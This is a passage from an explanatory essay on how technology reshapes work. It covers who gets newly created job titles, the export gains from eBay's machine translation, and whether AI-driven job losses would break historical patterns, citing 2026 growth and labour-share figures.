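National averages can hide heavy losses in a single trade. Suppose everyone starts on the same pay, then pay falls by 60% in a trade that employs 3% of workers and rises by 5% for everyone else. Average pay still rises by about 3%. Crafts calls it misguided to look to the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for traumatic shocks from labour-saving technology, but also writes that its effect on some workers was devastating.

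### Who gets new work

In the long run, much of the gain from technology reaches workers through jobs that did not exist before. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) measures how many Americans have such jobs. The researchers matched the job descriptions people wrote on census forms and surveys to the Census Bureau's official list of job titles, and noted when each title first appeared. In 2011–2023, 18.3% of workers had a job title that was new since 1970, such as cybersecurity analyst or conference planner.

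Earlier researchers could not see individual answers, so they assumed that if a tenth of the titles within an occupation were new, a tenth of its workers had new jobs. That method puts about one in three workers in new jobs over the same period. The widely quoted estimate that six in ten present jobs did not exist in 1940 comes from the same method, so it is probably too high.

The new jobs go disproportionately to people who are young, well educated, white, female and living in cities. Among similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold one of the new jobs than people who had only finished high school. Workers aged 55 to 64 were the least likely to hold one. The people who have often lost most when machines arrived, such as older compositors and telephone operators over 25, have nearly the opposite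 profile.

The kind of new work has also changed. In 1950, factory production and office support made up more than 40% of new work for people with less than four years of college. Those fields now make up less than a quarter, while health and personal services, which typically pay less, each provide more.

New work pays slightly better, by about 2% compared with similar workers in older jobs, and by about 4% when the job is linked to a new technology. The advantage is largest, at about 5%, for the newest job titles, which appeared between 2000 and 2018, and has disappeared for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think the extra pay rewards scarce skills and disappears as more people learn them. A displaced worker who retrains slowly may therefore miss most of it.

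Linked census records show that only 7.2% of people who had an older kind of job in 1940 were in new work ten years later, compared with 19% of those already in new work in 1940. These figures don't separate out displaced workers, whose chances may have been better or worse.

Government spending can bring new work to a particular place. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties. In 1940 these counties had no more new work than similar ones, but by 1950 new work's share of employment was 0.35 percentage points higher there. The increase was about the same for people who had lived there before the war, so not all the benefit went to newcomers. The effect was small compared with new work's national share of about 7%, but it reached people who would otherwise have had to move.

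### A measured gain from machine translation

Economists can sometimes measure the gains from a new technology much sooner than they could for cotton. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, studied a translation system that eBay introduced for its marketplace. The system translated buyers' searches, among other things, so that someone in Mexico could look for an American product in Spanish. They found it increased exports on the platform by 10.9%. An earlier version of the paper put the increase in American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America at 17.5%. Brynjolfsson told SciTechDaily that the effect on trade in these goods was the same as making the world 26% smaller.

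In a Kaldor–Hicks sum, the gain from the extra exports is the sellers' profit plus whatever the goods are worth to buyers above the price they paid. A seller who exports another $100 of goods that cost $90 to supply gains $10. Some buyers would otherwise have bought a similar product elsewhere, which reduces the net gain. Few small sellers would have paid a person to translate each listing, so this use of the software probably cost translators very little income. The gain from eBay's system and the losses of subtitlers come from largely separate uses of the same technology, and no published figure compares the two.

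### Whether AI could break the pattern

The Economist argues that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, because no technology has ever spread fast enough to keep large numbers of people out of work for long. It cites the economist Robert Gordon's finding that since 1300, output per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year. If new methods spread slowly, they should also destroy jobs slowly. The United States reached that maximum rate of growth in the mid-twentieth century, when workers at times moved between industries and occupations more than twice as fast as they do now, and wages rose.

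The obvious objection is hand spinning, which the Economist article does not mention. Schneider's evidence indicates that its loss left many village women short of work for about fifty years. The article notes that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, but that total can't show whether those women were included. Slow national growth also does not protect a single trade, as the American bottle blowers discovered.

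The Economist lists some signs that would suggest AI is different: output per person growing faster than 2.5% a year, together with a jump in profits and weak growth in real wages, and heavy job losses in many industries at once. It expects any serious disruption to show up in a recession, when companies have to make radical changes to survive.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, reported in Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). But that is one quarter's total growth, not a year's growth per person, and output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). The division of income is closer to the warning. International Business Times'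 *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, with 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI can't be the whole cause, since Autor and colleagues report that labour's share of income in American business, a different measure, had already fallen by about 10% between 2000 and 2020.
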